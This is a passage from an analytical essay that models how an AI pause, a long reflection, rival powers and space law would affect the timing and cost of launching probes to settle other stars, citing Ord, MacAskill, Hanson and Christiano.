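The most extreme argument for patience comes from an attempt to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that old civilisations may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. On this hypothesis, they have already expanded and are waiting for the universe to cool before they use the resources they hold.

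Computing is cheaper in the cold. Erasing one bit of information and releasing the waste heat into surroundings at temperature *T* takes at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Clever designs can avoid most erasures, but every computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing something. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor some 10³⁰ times colder, so a joule of energy will pay for up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. Used then, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computing than the whole observable universe could power now.

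The practical gain would be smaller. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling does not reduce. Sandberg and colleagues expect the universe to reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, when a joule would support about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

The hypothesis also requires that some civilisations matured long before ours, expanded over large volumes and solved their internal conflicts. They must be able to hold their territory, at least some must choose to wait, and their waiting must be nearly invisible to us. They wouldn't need to put out the stars while they waited. An average star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could turn the rest into energy would lose little by letting the star shine.

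Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument is based on the assumption that all waste heat must go into the background radiation. Today's universe has many other places to put it. A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits, and leave the disorder in the cold object, until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far its resources are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so it loses nothing by starting now.

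Waiting pays only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought everything to a single temperature. It can then do more work only by letting heat flow into the colder sky, and the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

*x* − 1 − ln *x*,

where *x* is the temperature of its store divided by that of the sky. For a store at 27 degrees above absolute zero, *x* is 10 today and would be 2.7 billion once the sky had cooled to a hundred-millionth of a degree. Waiting until then would allow about 400 million times as many erasures.

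The reply is convincing on the physics. Sandberg and colleagues had already noted that a civilisation could use other kinds of order besides energy to erase information, though they thought that creating a store of such order would usually take work. Both sides use simplified models, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the thinning of the background radiation might undermine both the original argument and their own reply.

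Neither side gives a reason to delay the first launch. In the aestivation hypothesis, civilisations claim their resources first and wait afterwards. Bennett and colleagues think the universe's cooling gives an extra reason to claim matter early, because even cold, inert material can form the walls of a container that traps some of today's radiation for later use. Stored matter remains available, but an unclaimed galaxy may drift out of reach or be claimed by someone else. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely. People with modest ambitions might still choose not to launch, since a small store of matter could give them as much computing as they wanted if they waited.

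### How a pause affects the best date

An AI pause delays the best launch date if a civilisation is waiting for faster probes and AI is what makes them faster. Suppose that in 2035 engineers could launch a settling probe that would reach the nearest star in 100 years, although they almost certainly won't be able to, and that probe speeds double every 100 years with human research and every ten years with advanced AI. The table shows when the probe should leave to arrive as early as possible.

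| Policy from 2035 | Best launch | Flight | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2063 | 14 years | 2077 |
| Ten-year pause | 2072 | 14 years | 2086 |
| Permanent ban on advanced AI | 2035 | 100 years | 2135 |

The ten-year pause delays both launch and arrival by nine years, so the pass-through is 0.9, as it was for research in the running example. The permanent ban makes the best launch date 28 years earlier, because progress becomes too slow to be worth waiting for, but the probe arrives 58 years later. Nobody can use the star before the probe arrives, so the launch date is a poor guide to the loss in this case. The same would happen with any pause longer than about 64 years if the engineers knew in advance how long it would last.

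Delaying only the launch would do less harm than pausing AI, because a pause slows improvements to the probe. If a legal dispute kept the probe on the ground from 2063 to 2073 while AI went on improving it, the probe would fly almost twice as fast as if it had left in 2063 and would arrive only about three years late.

The number of distant galaxies that probes can reach depends much more on how fast the probes eventually become than on when they leave. A pause that delayed probes capable of 99% of light speed by nine years would hardly change that number. A permanent ban that limited probes to 80% of light speed would put billions of galaxies out of reach.

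Energy could hold up the launch instead. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) treats energy supply as a separate constraint from the expectation that a better probe will soon be available. Launching the 35-tonne fission probe at half the speed of light would take 9.5 years of the world's present electricity supply. If governments stored a tenth of the supply each year from 2030, and the supply grew by 3.6% a year, they would have enough in about 2068. A probe ready in 2055 could not launch until then, and neither could one that a pause had delayed until 2065, so the pass-through would be 0.

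This result holds only if the store fills at a pace that doesn't depend on AI. If the energy came instead from collectors that AI-run factories built on Mercury, a pause would delay the factories and therefore the launch.

Pausing AI development could not change a launch date set by the movement of the stars or the cooling of the universe, but such dates are seldom worth waiting for. Barnard's Star, for example, is moving towards us. Readers of Centauri Dreams, citing astronomical papers, put its closest approach at about 3.8 light years, around the year 11,700. Waiting until then would shorten a flight at a tenth of light speed by 22 years, but it would delay the launch by more than 9,000 years.

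## Waiting by choice, and whether rivals would allow it

A civilisation could have a probe ready to launch and still hold it back because nobody has decided what it should build on arrival. This is the idea behind the long reflection, which the philosopher William MacAskill described in two interviews. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gives long extracts from them.

MacAskill's plan begins once humanity has cut the risk of extinction almost to zero and has far more intelligence and knowledge to draw on than it has today. Humanity then leaves the stars alone and works on ethics. He imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. His main reason comes from history. Aristotle cared deeply about ethics and still defended slavery, so people now are probably making mistakes just as bad, and settlers would take those mistakes with them. MacAskill compares the wait to a young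 person's thinking before choosing a career, and says that for a civilisation with billions of years ahead, tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes. (For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is closer to seven hours of an 80-year life, which is still not long for such a decision.)

Others have suggested very different lengths for the long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposes the idea, lists several in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021): centuries or more in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and thousands or millions of years from the researcher Wei Dai. In the second of his interviews, MacAskill went up to a million years. Carrying out even the shortest of these plans would delay cosmic expansion by far more than a ten-year AI pause could.

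*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a blog post by a colleague of MacAskill's at the research group Forethought, defends a much shorter wait. It concedes that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflected, and adds that Ord never meant his proposal as an exact plan. It argues that AI could soon do more moral thinking in a few years than humans could in 1,000.

The post also argues that a civilisation that settled the stars guided by the wrong theory of how to value populations might lose almost all the value it could have achieved, or do great harm. Totalism, a leading theory, adds up everyone's welfare, so under it the best future might be one that fills galaxies with barely happy minds. Under critical-level theories, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and subtracts value if it falls below, so that same future could be one of the worst.

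### Three kinds of wait

In the running example, probes are ready in 2055 without an AI pause and in 2065 after a ten-year one. A period of reflection affects the launch only if it is still going on when the probes are ready.

If a period of reflection begins when advanced AI arrives, a ten-year pause makes it start ten years late. If it lasts a century or more, the launch is ten years late too. If it lasts only five years, as the recent defence would allow, it ends long before the probes are ready and doesn't delay the launch. The pause still delays the launch by ten years, because the technology is late.

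MacAskill's period of reflection, however, starts when civilisation is safe, which may be well after AI arrives. Suppose that without a pause AI arrives in 2035 and the world then needs 20 years to bring the risk of extinction down. If a ten-year pause lets researchers do half of that work in advance, AI arrives in 2045 and the world is still safe by 2055. The reflection then begins and ends on the same dates, so the pause does not delay expansion. People who argue about AI safety disagree on whether a pause would help this much.

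If launches had to wait until a fixed date, for example under a treaty that forbade them before 2150, a pause in AI development wouldn't delay expansion as long as the technology was still ready by then. Treaties sometimes include such dates, though usually in a weaker form. Under the 1991 protocol that bans mining in Antarctica, any of the treaty's voting members can call a conference to review the ban starting in 2048, but the ban doesn't lapse then.

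MacAskill's version is more open-ended, since he wants people to take as long as they need. If the reflection ends when people have understood enough, the effect of a pause depends on how much of the thinking AI does. The table assumes that 200 years of work remain in 2035 at human pace, that AI can do its part 250 times as fast (1,000 years' worth in four years), and that people keep working on the whole task during the pause.

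| Share of the thinking that only people can do | Reflection ends (no pause / ten-year pause) | Launch (no pause / ten-year pause) | Delay from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2036 / 2046 | 2055 / 2065 | 10 years |
| Half | 2135 / 2140 | 2135 / 2140 | 5 years |
| All | 2235 / 2235 | 2235 / 2235 | None |

If AI does all the thinking, the reflection finishes so early that the launch date depends on the factories instead. If people do all of it, the launch date depends on the reflection, and a pause makes no difference because people could think just as well without advanced AI. In this example, the reflection delays the launch if it includes more than about 20 years of work that only people can do.

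### How much of the thinking needs AI

MacAskill would have AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new kinds of experience that people could learn from. People would judge the results, at least at first, and might hand over more of the judging to AI over a very long period. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill says it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell a clever AI to work out what is right and then do it. AI would speed up the arguments, but 10 billion people would still have to hear them and make up their minds.

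The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks people have most reason to trust moral change of the familiar kind, in which they talk, adjust their norms a little and raise new generations. Raising a new generation takes about 25 years with or without AI. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* gives another reason to go slowly. Any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain that nobody checks against the world will probably contain a serious mistake. This reader would rather reflect while expanding than delay expansion by much.

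There is a fair case that much of the reflection would go at human speed, but a pause would shorten it only by the thinking people actually did during the pause, and few people are doing any now. Wei Dai complained, in a discussion with Christiano, that almost nobody was studying how communities could deliberate well or agree not to manipulate one another. MacAskill's 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 10¹⁴ person-years of work. Ten thousand philosophers working through a ten-year pause would do 100,000 person-years, a billionth as much. Person-years are a crude measure, because one good argument can save a great deal of debate, but an ordinary pause, with philosophy departments working as usual, would probably shorten a reflection on MacAskill's scale very little.

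Governments could also count the pause as the start of the reflection. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asks whether a moratorium on advanced AI that lasted decades, until governments reached some consensus, would count as a long reflection. If it did, a century of reflection would run from 2035 to 2135 with or without AI.

### Hanson's objection

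Hanson doubts that anyone could prevent irreversible change for so long without bringing about something worse. Societies normally change through many small choices that point the same way, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Hanson argues that to prevent this for centuries, some authority would have to interfere far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that such an authority would deserve the name "world government".

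Hanson also fears that the wait would never end, so expansion would never start. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate would come to think such a world proper, perhaps ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay Hanson draws on, Stocker likewise wonders why a civilisation that had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would want to stop.

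Ord wants much less control than this. In the passages of his book that Hanson quotes, he warns against a single world state, which might turn totalitarian or lock in bad values, and asks only for "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A commenter in the forum discussion suggests forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, not those that are merely very hard to reverse. Another replies that the line is hard to draw, since with enough effort people could reverse almost anything short of extinction.

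*Long reflection*, an entry in the forum's wiki, describes a different problem. To become safe, humanity may have to settle some of the questions it planned to leave for the reflection. The two stages would then overlap, and nobody could say exactly when the reflection began.

Hanson's objection is strong against freezing society but much weaker against a ban on launching probes to settle other star systems. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions, and a launch to another star is a very clear example of such an action. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposes a narrow ban of this kind, which would block the steps most likely to be irreversible, such as launching self-replicating probes, without restricting the rest of life.

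Inspectors could probably watch for launches without monitoring everybody, because a launcher longer than the distance from the Earth to the Sun would be hard to hide. The factories that build it would be easier to hide. A small self-copying factory could leave Earth on an ordinary rocket, disguised as a mining project, and grow on an asteroid. If governments banned such factories too, nobody could start building until the reflection ended, and the first launch would come about ten years later.

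Hanson has since written about whether the world could make such decisions. *Beware Competent World Govt* repeats an old worry that a world government might decay or decide to prevent colonisation of the universe, though he thinks present forms of government are too incompetent to manage a whole world. *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* observes that countries already converge on many policies without a world government, because the elites who make policy share one culture. This convergence makes a voluntary ban on launches look easier than his 2021 post implied. It also makes it easier for the whole world to abandon space colonisation without a dictator, simply because the idea becomes unfashionable.

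### Fast ships and slow people

In a post on separating deliberation from competition, Christiano suggests that people could take their time working out what they want while AI systems compete on their behalf. The AIs would earn money, build infrastructure and keep their owners safe. If the AIs are good enough, the conclusions the owners reach don't depend much on the competition around them. Stopping the competition altogether would also work, but he thinks this would be very difficult because it would mean halting any economic development that could give somebody an advantage later.

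A commenter on the post objected that efficient competition would send ships out as fast as possible, some of them to places from which they could never again communicate with the rest of humanity. Christiano replied that he was not very worried, because minds running at computer speed would do so much thinking before anyone left the Solar System that there would be ample time to strike bargains.

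In a follow-up, a commenter accepted this for digital minds but not for biological humans, whose discussions might take longer than launching the fastest possible ships. The commenter inferred that Christiano must expect a worldwide pause before large-scale settlement. Christiano conceded much of the point. He said that fast ships that mattered to the outcome could leave around the time of the singularity, the burst of progress that follows advanced AI, rather than decades later. He estimated that society would lose about a billionth of all value for each year of delay. He said speed would matter at first mainly for claiming nearby stars, if they belonged to whoever got there first, and he thought the world would probably drop that rule before anyone left.

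He expected strong global coordination before colonisation but was much less sure that it would cause a long delay. His post had imagined people having ten years or more, perhaps a generation, to deliberate, and he now wondered whether that was realistic. His best single guess, which he didn't think was especially likely to be right, was that many people would keep deliberating for years or decades, under quickly reached agreements that kept them from losing out by being slow.

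On this picture, the agreement comes before the launch, and people do most of their thinking after the launch, including deciding what to do with the stars they have claimed. AI systems reach the agreement quickly, so it barely delays the ships, and a ten-year AI pause delays them by about ten years.

In an interview, MacAskill mentions a similar arrangement in which the world would divide the universe into ten billion parts, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let people trade. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count of the galaxies reachable at 99% of light speed, each person would get about four tenths of a galaxy, which is still billions of stars. MacAskill suspects that dividing the universe this way isn't the best process, because if there is a right answer in ethics, many owners might miss it.

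Wei Dai thinks people will lose more than half of all potential value by failing to deliberate well. Christiano guesses they will lose 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. On Bostrom's arithmetic, even Christiano's lower figures would justify a very long wait if it prevented some of those mistakes.

### What the first launcher gains

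If humanity as a whole waits a year, it loses only a billionth of the stars, but a power with a rival has a much stronger reason to launch early. Suppose that two powers have identical probes and that each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. If they launch together, they get half each. If one launches a year early, its probes reach every star a year before its rival's, and it gets them all. Launching first therefore gains a power half of all the stars, which is 500 million times as many as the two would lose between them by both waiting a year.

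The temptation to launch early is smaller in practice because no two probes would be identical. Under the overtaking rule in Sandberg's race model, a probe that leaves ten years late but flies at 80.8% of light speed passes one flying at 80% after about 800 light years. The early launcher would keep the stars closer than that, but they number fewer than ten million, less than a ten-thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. Over the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, an extra 0.0004% of speed makes up for a ten-year delay. A power that expected to build slightly faster probes could therefore wait, provided it didn't mind losing the nearby stars.

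Nearby stars would probably matter, because they supply the energy and materials for the fleets that go further. The Solar System's resources matter even sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that fast AI progress would bring.

The first mover might also gain a lasting military advantage. In a Forethought podcast episode released on 10 November 2026, researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock others out of space. Whoever industrialised space first would get scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure, and material that did not need to be launched from Earth.

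Rivals could fight back by jamming and hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. They would have good reason to do this early, before the leader became too strong. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out but not use it, though Chinese or Russian planners could hardly rely on that.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a contest that starts on Earth and moves to space in its second stage, when one power outgrows all the others by taking resources beyond the planet. A commenter doubts that the second stage adds much, because Earth has so much room for growth that the winner might emerge there first. If so, the winner would have no rivals and could wait as long as it liked before expanding into space. The author replies that a power might still get ahead by being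 the first to start an industrial explosion in space, or by reaching resources first and defending them.

Much depends on whether anyone can defend a star system. Finnveden, a researcher writing on the same forum, leans towards thinking that defence wins, because an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny, very distant target that the defender can move unpredictably. He calls this only one argument and isn't very confident in it. If he is right, whoever claims a star first will tend to keep it, which makes rushing more attractive. If attack wins, claims are worth less, but wars during an unregulated expansion could burn up the resources. Christiano thought this possibility might be the most likely single reason for having to settle everything in advance.

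### Why a launch is hard to take back

A civilisation unsure whether to settle space could launch now and reflect on the way. Kao, in a comment on the forum, asks why travellers shouldn't do their long reflection during the thousands or millions of years they will spend in transit. If they concluded that settling space was wrong, they could turn round or, at worst, destroy themselves.

Turning round would take an enormous amount of fuel. The 31-tonne fission probe that can stop from half the speed of light would have to weigh about 32 million tonnes to stop and then fly home at the same speed. Even then, it would have no fuel left to stop when it got back.

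An order to self-destruct weighs nothing, but it has to catch up. If the order leaves Earth *t* years after a probe that travels at a fraction *s* of light speed, it reaches the probe

*t* / (1 − *s*)

years after launch. An order sent ten years late catches a probe flying at 80% of light speed 50 years after it left, and one flying at 99% after 1,000 years. A probe bound for the nearest star at 80% would already have arrived, and would be building, unless the order left within about a year of the launch. After that the order would have to reach every copy the probe had made.

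The probe must also be built to obey a self-destruct command. Its builders might leave the command out because an enemy could steal it. A rival watching the launch couldn't check whether the command existed, and so would have to treat every launch as final. Finnveden is more hopeful about control after departure. He expects very clever AI to exist well before anyone settles other stars, and thinks AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from doing anything forbidden. Before the first ship leaves, everyone would have to agree on what the monitors should forbid.

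### What the law says now

The main law on claiming territory in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. It bars countries from claiming a celestial body by declaring sovereignty over it, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The treaty sets no limit on distance, so as written the ban covers the planets of other stars as well as the Moon.

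The Outer Space Treaty is less strict about weapons than people often assume. The Belfer Center's *New space race* says the treaty establishes that space should be used for peaceful purposes, but its specific bans are narrower. It prohibits military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies, while in open space it prohibits only stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A country may therefore put conventional interceptors in orbit, as the United States plans to do with its Golden Dome missile defence system.

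The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid sending a self-replicating probe to another star, and its first article leaves every country free to explore and use space. Governments must avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and must consult other governments before doing anything that might interfere harmfully with their activities in space. A lawyer could try to apply these rules to self-replicating probes. Governments must also authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, so some government would be responsible for a privately launched probe.

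The treaty doesn't settle who owns extracted material. A 2015 US law lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg and others passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put such resources under an international regime, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A probe that turned a planet into solar collectors would look very much like appropriation by use, but no court has ruled on such a case, and the treaty has no enforcement body. Any member can leave on a year's notice, so a country could spend ten years building under the treaty and withdraw just before it launched.

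For now, the law imposes no wait. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that trying to delay risky moves may not be enough on its own, because serious delays in space, as in AI, can require more agreement between countries than anyone can achieve. Companies want to grow, and governments worry about spying and about an adversary dominating space. *Space governance* argues that it is more promising to decide early how to allocate property, resolve disputes and restrict weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want work on a legal framework for claims beyond Earth to begin before AI speeds everything up.

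Guaranteed shares would remove most of the reason to race, since a power that waited would not lose its share to a rival. They might not delay the launch, however, because a power with undisputed title to a thousand stars could set off for them at once.

### How long a promise would have to hold

Restraint lasts only until the first power breaks it, so a longer planned wait requires every power to be more reliable. The risk of a breach must stay below about 0.7% a year to give an even chance that nobody launches during a century in which somebody could. For a wait of 10,000 years, it must stay below one in 14,000 a year. No treaty between rivals has shown that level of reliability, which gives some support to Hanson's view that a very long wait would need very strong control.

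A leaky promise also absorbs much less of an AI pause. Suppose that a treaty forbids launches for another *G* years after the probes are ready, and that in each of those years there is a chance *q* that somebody launches anyway. The average wait is then about

(1 − e^(−*qG*)) / *q*

years. The table applies this to a treaty that runs until 2150.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Average launch, no pause | Average launch, ten-year pause | Delay |
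|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2150 | 2150 | None |
| 0.1% | 2146 | 2146 | 10 months |
| 2% | 2098 | 2106 | 8 years |
| Certain, as soon as anyone can launch | 2055 | 2065 | 10 years |

If the treaty has a 2% chance of breaking each year, it still delays the first launch by more than 40 years on average. Yet a ten-year pause delays the launch by more than eight years further, because nobody can break the treaty until the probes exist, and the pause makes the probes late. Even a long wait can therefore do little to absorb a pause unless it ends on its scheduled date.

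### States that can pause AI

An AI pause and restraint in space would require agreement from largely the same countries. In both cases, each country would have to give up a possible lead, let the others check that it is keeping its word, and trust that the deal will last. Countries that managed one agreement could probably manage the other.

This makes it easy to blame a pause for delays it didn't cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the great powers are cooperative. Cooperative powers have a 50% chance of pausing AI for ten years and, separately, a 60% chance of keeping a ban on launches until 2150. For uncooperative powers, the chances are 5% and 10%. If the ban fails, the probes leave as soon as they are ready.

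The average launch then comes in about 2110 in futures with a pause and about 2077 in those without one. Most of that gap comes from the ban on launches, which cooperative powers might have kept even without a pause. The ten-year pause itself delays launch by less than five years on average, because it adds no delay when the ban holds, as it does in 53% of the futures with a pause. Using the ban's 30% rate across all futures instead would ignore the link between the pause and the ban, and would give an average delay of seven years.

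A pause could also make restraint more likely, in which case it would cause part of the extra delay. Inspectors who had learned to check data centres might go on to check launchers, and governments that had kept one promise for ten years might trust each other to keep another. In the same example, each percentage point that a pause adds to the chance of a ban lasting until 2150 delays the average launch by another ten months. Adding ten points would delay it by eight and a half years, which is longer than the delay from AI arriving later.

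A pause would also affect the timing of negotiations. Christiano describes two people who would gladly have promised to treat each other well while neither knew who would end up stronger, but who negotiate so slowly that they find out before they finish. The winner then has no need to promise anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress explodes. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Ten more years at the ordinary pace would give diplomats a much better chance of agreeing how to divide up the stars before anyone knew who could reach them first.

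Whether an AI pause suggests that rivals could also agree to delay space expansion depends on the kind of pause. A law that binds only American developers would show that Congress can act, but it would be little evidence of whether the United States and China can reach an agreement. A pause might intensify the rivalry in space if governments that could no longer compete in AI spent the money on rockets instead. A country with nearly all of the world's launch capacity might see a ten-year pause as time to extend its lead.

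Parrack and Davidson also discuss how American strength in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race ever happens. For instance, America could offer not to shut China out of orbit in return for Chinese limits on AI. The AI pause and the restraint in space would then be parts of one agreement, and a breach of either could end both. If the agreement ended three years into a ten-year pause, AI would arrive about three years late, and the first probes could leave in 2058 with no agreement to delay them.

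## What a later start would cost

If the first probes leave in 2065 instead of 2055, they arrive ten years later wherever they go and can no longer reach some galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of space keeps carrying the most distant ones out of range.

### Three galaxies a year

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how fast this happens. Light that set out at the Big Bang could eventually cover 62.9 billion light years, measured by how far apart galaxies are today. It has covered 46.4 billion so far. Light leaving now can therefore cover only the remaining 16.5 billion, which is the radius of the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

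Light that leaves a year later gets one light year less far. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a small fall in the radius causes a proportional fall in volume three times as large:

share lost per year ≈ 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Armstrong's figure of slightly more than one galaxy a year is consistent with a lower count of galaxies in the same space. Ord's rate is about twice the upper limit of one part in ten billion that the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki gives for astronomical waste.

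The table applies it to a ten-year delay in AI.

| Pass-through | Delay to the start | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1 in 550 million | About 30 |
| 0.3 | 3 years | 1 in 1.8 billion | About 9 |
| 0 | None | None | None |

A delay of 50 million years would put 1% of the affectable universe out of reach, and a delay of a billion years would put roughly 20% out of reach. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

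These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density as space expands. Measurements agree with this to within about 10%. If dark energy thinned out quickly enough for the acceleration to stop, light could eventually reach any galaxy, so a delay would put none of them out of reach. If it grew denser, it would one day tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and each year of delay would leave one year less before that happened.

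### Slower probes and burning stars

Slower probes lose the same share of reachable galaxies for each year of delay. The reach of a probe that stops often is proportional to its speed, so a lower speed shrinks the reach and its yearly loss by the same factor. The number of galaxies lost falls with the cube of the speed, to about 1.6 a year at 80% of light speed, 0.4 a year at half of light speed, and one every 300 years or so at a tenth of light speed. Ord expects this to hold down to about 2% of light speed, below which the results depend on how galaxies cluster near us.

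Stars keep burning while probes are delayed, so a civilisation that lives on starlight loses ten years of it at every star it reaches ten years late. How much this matters depends on how long the stars will shine. If they stayed useful for only a billion years, the loss from each year of delay would be about five times the loss from receding galaxies. But the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new stars will keep forming for at least another trillion. Even at the speed of light, probes would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range. By then, the Sun-like stars that shine in those galaxies today will have gone out, whether the probes left in 2055 or 2065.

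Starlight is also a tiny part of the energy in a star's mass. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that drew power from black holes could get far more out of the same star. The Sun radiates about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass each year, so a year's delay would waste roughly one part in a trillion of the energy such a civilisation could use from each Sun-like star. That is less than a hundredth of what it would lose from receding galaxies. The starlight lost during a delay therefore matters mainly to people who expect their descendants never to find a better source of energy.

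### Moving the whole of history

The number of galaxies settled is a poor measure of value if the civilisation that settles them achieves little there or lasts only a short time. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* takes a more general approach. It plots the value humanity achieves each year as a curve, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward shifts the curve left, and delaying it shifts the curve right.

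Suppose that humanity ends on a date set from outside, such as when the last stars burn out. Moving progress forward by δ*t* years then changes the total by about

(final value per year − present value per year) × δ*t*.

Advancing history by δ*t* years removes that many years at today's level of value and adds the same number at the final level. A delay does the reverse. If the final year is worth a million times as much as this one, a ten-year delay loses almost ten million times the value of the present year.

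Now suppose that the end moves with progress, perhaps because humanity sooner or later invents something that destroys it. In that case the change is about

−(present value per year) × δ*t*,

so a ten-year delay *adds* ten years at today's level. All the later years still happen, but ten more years like this one come first. In an essay for Forethought, Ord compares advancing progress in this case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

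Ord lists asteroids and the death of the Sun among the ends that come at a fixed time, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy among those that a later start would push back. He doesn't try to settle which kind is likelier. Cosmic expansion could involve either. Stars burn out regardless of when expansion starts, but a civilisation that lives on stored matter and starts ten years late can also finish ten years late.

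Delay also lets galaxies recede out of reach, which permanently lowers the curve as well as shifting it. Ord calls a proportional lowering of this kind a diminution. Unlike the loss from a pure shift, the loss from a diminution grows with the length of the future. If most of the future is about as good as its final year, a one-year shift with a fixed end loses one year's worth of value, while a year's worth of receding galaxies loses one part in 5.5 billion of the future's total value. The galaxies are therefore the larger loss only if civilisation lasts more than about 5.5 billion years.

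Both formulas describe a shift in all of progress together, but an AI pause slows only one part of it. AI is then the kind of lagging domain Ord describes, one that holds back the others. The δ*t* in the formula is therefore only the part of the AI delay that also delays those other domains.

A pause might also change the shape of the curve. Ord points out that if advancing all progress were bad but advancing some parts of it were good, advancing the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything, so there might be a case for holding those parts back. If AI were one of them, a pause would give institutions and safety research time to catch up and might make the future longer. The formula for a shift leaves out both this benefit and the danger of spending the extra years on one vulnerable planet. Suppose that each year before expansion carries a one-in-a-million chance that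 something unrelated to AI destroys civilisation, and that expansion would remove this risk. A year's delay would then lose about 5,500 times as much through the extra risk as through receding galaxies.

### Large numbers and small shares

Starting ten years late would lose 10²² potential lives by Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, or about 30 galaxies by Ord's figures. Either loss is a minute share of what humanity could have. People tend to conclude that delay is a disaster when they cite the number of lives, and that it hardly matters when they cite the share.

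The two measures don't really conflict. The number of lives lost is enormous because the total is enormous, so other changes to the total also involve enormous numbers of lives. If each galaxy could support 10²⁰ lives, losing 30 galaxies would mean 3 × 10²¹ fewer lives, but a tiny improvement in how the other 17.5 billion turn out would add just as many. The number of lives per galaxy multiplies the loss and the gain equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

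In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) denies that receding galaxies call for "a grand strategy of haste". In a later paper, he says a year's wait would be worthwhile if, for example, it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, improved the chance of surviving until launch by the same amount, or led a civilisation to do that much better with each galaxy it reaches. For speed, even a third of that would be enough, because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the speed.

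Some people will still want to count lives rather than shares. By that measure, a pause loses nothing only if the pass-through is exactly zero, and nobody can be certain that it is. Even a delay of three and a half days loses about 3% of a galaxy.

But almost any other delay also causes a loss by this standard. Ord puts the loss at thousands of stars every second, so an hour's lunch break for the launch crew would lose at least 20 million stars. The break is still worthwhile if it makes the crew even slightly less likely to destroy the probe. People who count lives must likewise ask whether a pause gains more lives than it loses. A ten-year pause breaks even if it raises the chance of a good future by one in 550 million at a pass-through of 1, or by one in 1.8 billion at 0.3.

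The pass-through would decide the matter only if a pause had no other effect on the long-term future, good or bad, at least as large as the loss of galaxies. That is very hard to believe of a policy that stops the world's most powerful technology for ten years. If the pause raised the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a million, the added risk would outweigh the lost galaxies by a factor of 550 and would be a much better argument against the pause than astronomical waste.

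### If others are expanding too

All these figures assume that no other civilisation is competing for the galaxies. A civilisation that has competitors has more to lose from a late start, because rivals may permanently take the galaxies it doesn't reach in time.

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates where the border would form between two civilisations that spread at the same speed and keep whatever they reach first, without fighting or sharing. The border runs through the points that both reach at the same moment. If one started earlier, the border is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the later starter's home.

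In the main example, the younger civilisation sees the older one just before setting out itself. The next table applies Olson's formula for the final volumes to a rival that began 3 billion light years away, and then delays the younger civilisation's start by ten years. It uses Ord's estimate of the density of galaxies.

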